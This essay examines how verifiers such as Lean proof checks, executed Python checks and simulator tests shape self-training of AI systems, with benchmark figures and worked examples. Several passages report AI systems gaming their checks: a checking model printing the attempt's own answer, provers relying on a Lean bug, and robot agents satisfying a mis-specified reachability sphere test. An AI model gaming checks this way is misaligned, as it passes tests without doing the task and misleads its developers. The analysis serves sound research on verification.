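A proof checker can also correct a vote. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, take the most common of eight answers to a mathematical question and try to prove it correct:

1. A language model writes up to eight Lean translations of the question and proposed answer together.
2. Another model compares the translations with the original and picks one.
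3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks.
4. If a proof succeeds, every attempt with the majority answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

A failed proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. JURY-RL then withdraws its support for the majority answer and rewards the others according to how common they are. If a share $\alpha$ of the attempts gave the majority answer, the rewards are

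$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_i$ is the share of the other non-majority attempts that agree with attempt $i$, $\bar z$ is its average, and $c$ is 0.01.

In the earlier problem, the answers were 7, 7, 12, 3, 9, 15, 20 and 31, and 12 was right. If Lean finds no proof for 7, JURY-RL exactly reverses the scores from a plain vote, so 12 and the five wrong answers other than 7 all become more likely.

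The fallback is less helpful when the minority answers agree with one another. Suppose four attempts give one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. After GRPO's scaling, the scores for these answers are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42, respectively. This effectively favors the second answer, and a correct answer that appeared only once would get the heaviest penalty.

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them mathematical:

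| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check, falling back on the vote | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Proof check, falling back on no reward | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL beat majority voting on all three models and roughly matched training with true answers. But the third row casts doubt on how precise these comparisons are. Under that scheme, the majority answer earns 1 whether or not Lean proves it, which is the same reward as a plain majority vote. The scores for the two Qwen models still differ from the plain vote by 4 and 7 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the danger of rewarding an unverified majority, but the plain vote has the same danger. Unless the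 code differs from the published formula, the gap shows how much two runs of one method can vary, and it is larger than JURY-RL's lead over voting on either Qwen model. Repeated training runs would show how much of the lead is real.

The whole Lean pipeline had a precision of 84.5% on the training problems, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge, but it accepted only 88.0% of right answers, compared with the judge's 96.1%. If both saw the same answers, the pipeline let through about half as many wrong ones. Nearly one in six of the answers it accepted was still wrong. Chen and colleagues put the prover's own false-positive rate at zero and attribute the errors to the earlier stages. A bad translation that was harmless in AlphaProof's training can cause a false positive in JURY-RL, which uses the proof as evidence about the original question.

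The proof checks also took about 200 seconds per training step at first, on top of 100 seconds for the training. Storing the results reduced the checking time later, when the same answers came up again.

### Votes weighted by executed checks

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a check that requires fewer resources. For each attempt, a language model writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt counts as verified and gets several votes, typically five, while every other attempt gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training proceeds as in TTRL.

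This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, which is one and a half problems out of 30. The effect was much larger on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. Majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while executed checks raised it to 78.5%. The checking model translated the clues into constraints and passed them to a solver. If the translation is right, a solver that can work out the whole puzzle is nearly as good as an answer key.

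The mathematical checks were much less precise. On attempts by three of the learners, their precision was 25%, 39% and 38%, so most "verified" attempts were wrong. Precision was low partly because right answers were rare. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 13% of attempts were right, so a verified attempt was about twice as likely to be right as an average one. The check accepted 51.5% of right attempts and about 24% of wrong ones, which makes $J$ about 0.28.

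With five votes for a verified attempt, a right attempt casts 0.515 × 5 + 0.485 × 1, or about 3.1 votes on average, and a wrong one casts about 1.9. Discarding every unverified attempt looks better still by this measure, because right attempts would then have an advantage of 2.2 to 1 instead of 1.6 to 1. Yet strict filtering was the one setting that reduced performance. The explanation must lie in how the errors fall on individual questions. Here are two invented questions:

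| | Attempts | Verified | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, right answer | 8 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Question A, wrong answer | 12 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Question B, right answer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Question B, wrong answer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The plain vote gets question A wrong and the filter gets question B wrong, but the weighted vote gets both right. Cases like question B can easily arise if the checking model can't write a working program for that kind of problem. All the correct attempts then fail the check, and one false positive decides the label. Weighting lets a weak check settle a close vote without letting it overturn a large majority.

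Even when a check is used only to weight votes, it has to be informative. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote the checking programs, a small learner's average score fell from 15.7% with plain voting to 14.3% with weighted voting. The checking model often copied the attempt's answer into a print statement, which the interpreter ran without error.

### What the kernel cannot check

The Lean kernel has a similar limitation, since it can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such statements in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A correct formula can therefore change meaning in translation without causing an error. Other statements leave out a condition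 or cover only half of the original problem. One had contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything.

The researchers' automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. Many problems appear in several versions, and one problem can raise several warnings, so the warnings don't show that nearly half the problems are broken. The tools certified a fault in 398 cases. Exactly half of these involved unproved claims that ProverBench's files introduced as axioms, which a prover could cite without proof.

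Faults in a statement can make a problem impossible or too easy. The researchers repaired 20 statements with certified faults and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved 3 of the repaired statements and the other solved 2. In another collection, strengthening statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe an AI system that solved number 124 in a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

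In a training loop, an impossible statement mostly wastes computation, because every attempt fails and gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Statements that are too easy, such as those with contradictory assumptions, are more dangerous, because a model rewarded for finding contradictions could start looking for them in every problem. The software around the kernel can also have loopholes. A bug in older versions of Lean let some incomplete proofs appear to pass, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained by reinforcement learning, depended on it.

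Checking the translations is hard to automate. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a translation model whose reported accuracy of 97% fell to 67% when a Lean expert judged its output. Checking only that Lean can read a statement is a much weaker test, which the translator in JURY-RL passed on 95.4% of MATH-500 problems.

Language models can help find suspicious statements. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to review them. Newer projects also assess faithfulness separately. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses language-model judges and human reviewers to grade translations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) has an AI auditor compare each Lean statement with the published paper.

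### A robot that kept passing its tests

A system can pass physical tests without making progress on the task itself. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran an improvement loop for 123 rounds on a simulated kitchen robot. In each round, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models studied the robot's failures, then rewrote its skills or installed new vision models. The system adopted a change only if it passed physical tests in the simulator. The loop changed the robot's software instead of training a model, but the tests selected changes much as a checker selects attempts in self-training.

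The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about fifteen steps. The agents could make progress when the feedback was correct. After the evaluator reported that the condiments were out of view, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and built a working search skill. Accepted changes accumulated over the 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

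Some tests measured the wrong thing. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The robot learned to park so that the object was on the surface of the sphere, and hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of it. The arm then couldn't reach the object to grasp it. On an easier task, placing an object in a sink, most successes were accidents in which the robot dropped the object and it fell in. A check of the final position counts these accidents as successes, just as STaR's answer key counted lucky guesses as correct.

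Other tests were too narrow. About two dozen changes passed because they worked on the same recorded failures that the agents had used to write them. When the old and new versions performed differently in fresh scenes, Wang repeated the trials, and nearly half of the differences disappeared.

Early failures also hid improvements to later steps. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ after the steps before it, improving step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$ changes the chance of completing the whole task by

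$$\Delta S = \Big(\prod_{i<j} p_i\Big)\,\Delta p_j\,\Big(\prod_{i>j} p_i\Big)$$

Suppose a task has five steps, with a 40% chance of completing the first and 50% for each of the others. Raising the fourth step's chance to 80% adds only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percentage points, to the overall success rate. In 20 tests from the start of the task, the robot would reach the improved step about twice. More than half of the real fridge attempts failed at the first step, so nearly all the accepted changes were to perception, and later skills got little practice. Starting some tests partway through the task would help and is easy to do in a simulator.

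The most persistent failure was in finding the top shelf. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, so the agents wrote geometric rules to do it. The rules grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. Over 27 attempts at a fix, the rules always worked on one of two recorded scenes and never on the other. A general vision-language model identified the right shelf in all four images Wang tried, but the agents considered this type of model only after a person suggested it. The versions they then installed never ran on the robot, because no skill called them.

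People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and memory, about two for every change the loop accepted. Wang concludes that these parts limited the loop more than the agents did. The evidence comes from a single run without a control group, so it can't show how much each fault mattered, but the sphere and the sink are clear examples of tests that rewarded the wrong result.

### AI research

Only some AI research tasks have a computable result. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports on Claude's ability to make training code run faster. A program can time the code before and after each change, so a learner could practise this thousands of times. A developer would still have to check that the faster code trains an equally good model, since skipping part of the training would also save time.

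Success on an open-ended research question can't be measured this way. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Running the code could show that an experiment had finished, but judging whether the result answered the question required researchers who knew the subject.

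Two papers are a small sample, and later models may do better. Training on such verdicts would be expensive in any case. JURY-RL used eight attempts at each of 128 questions per training step, so a loop of that size would need 1,024 expert reviews per step.
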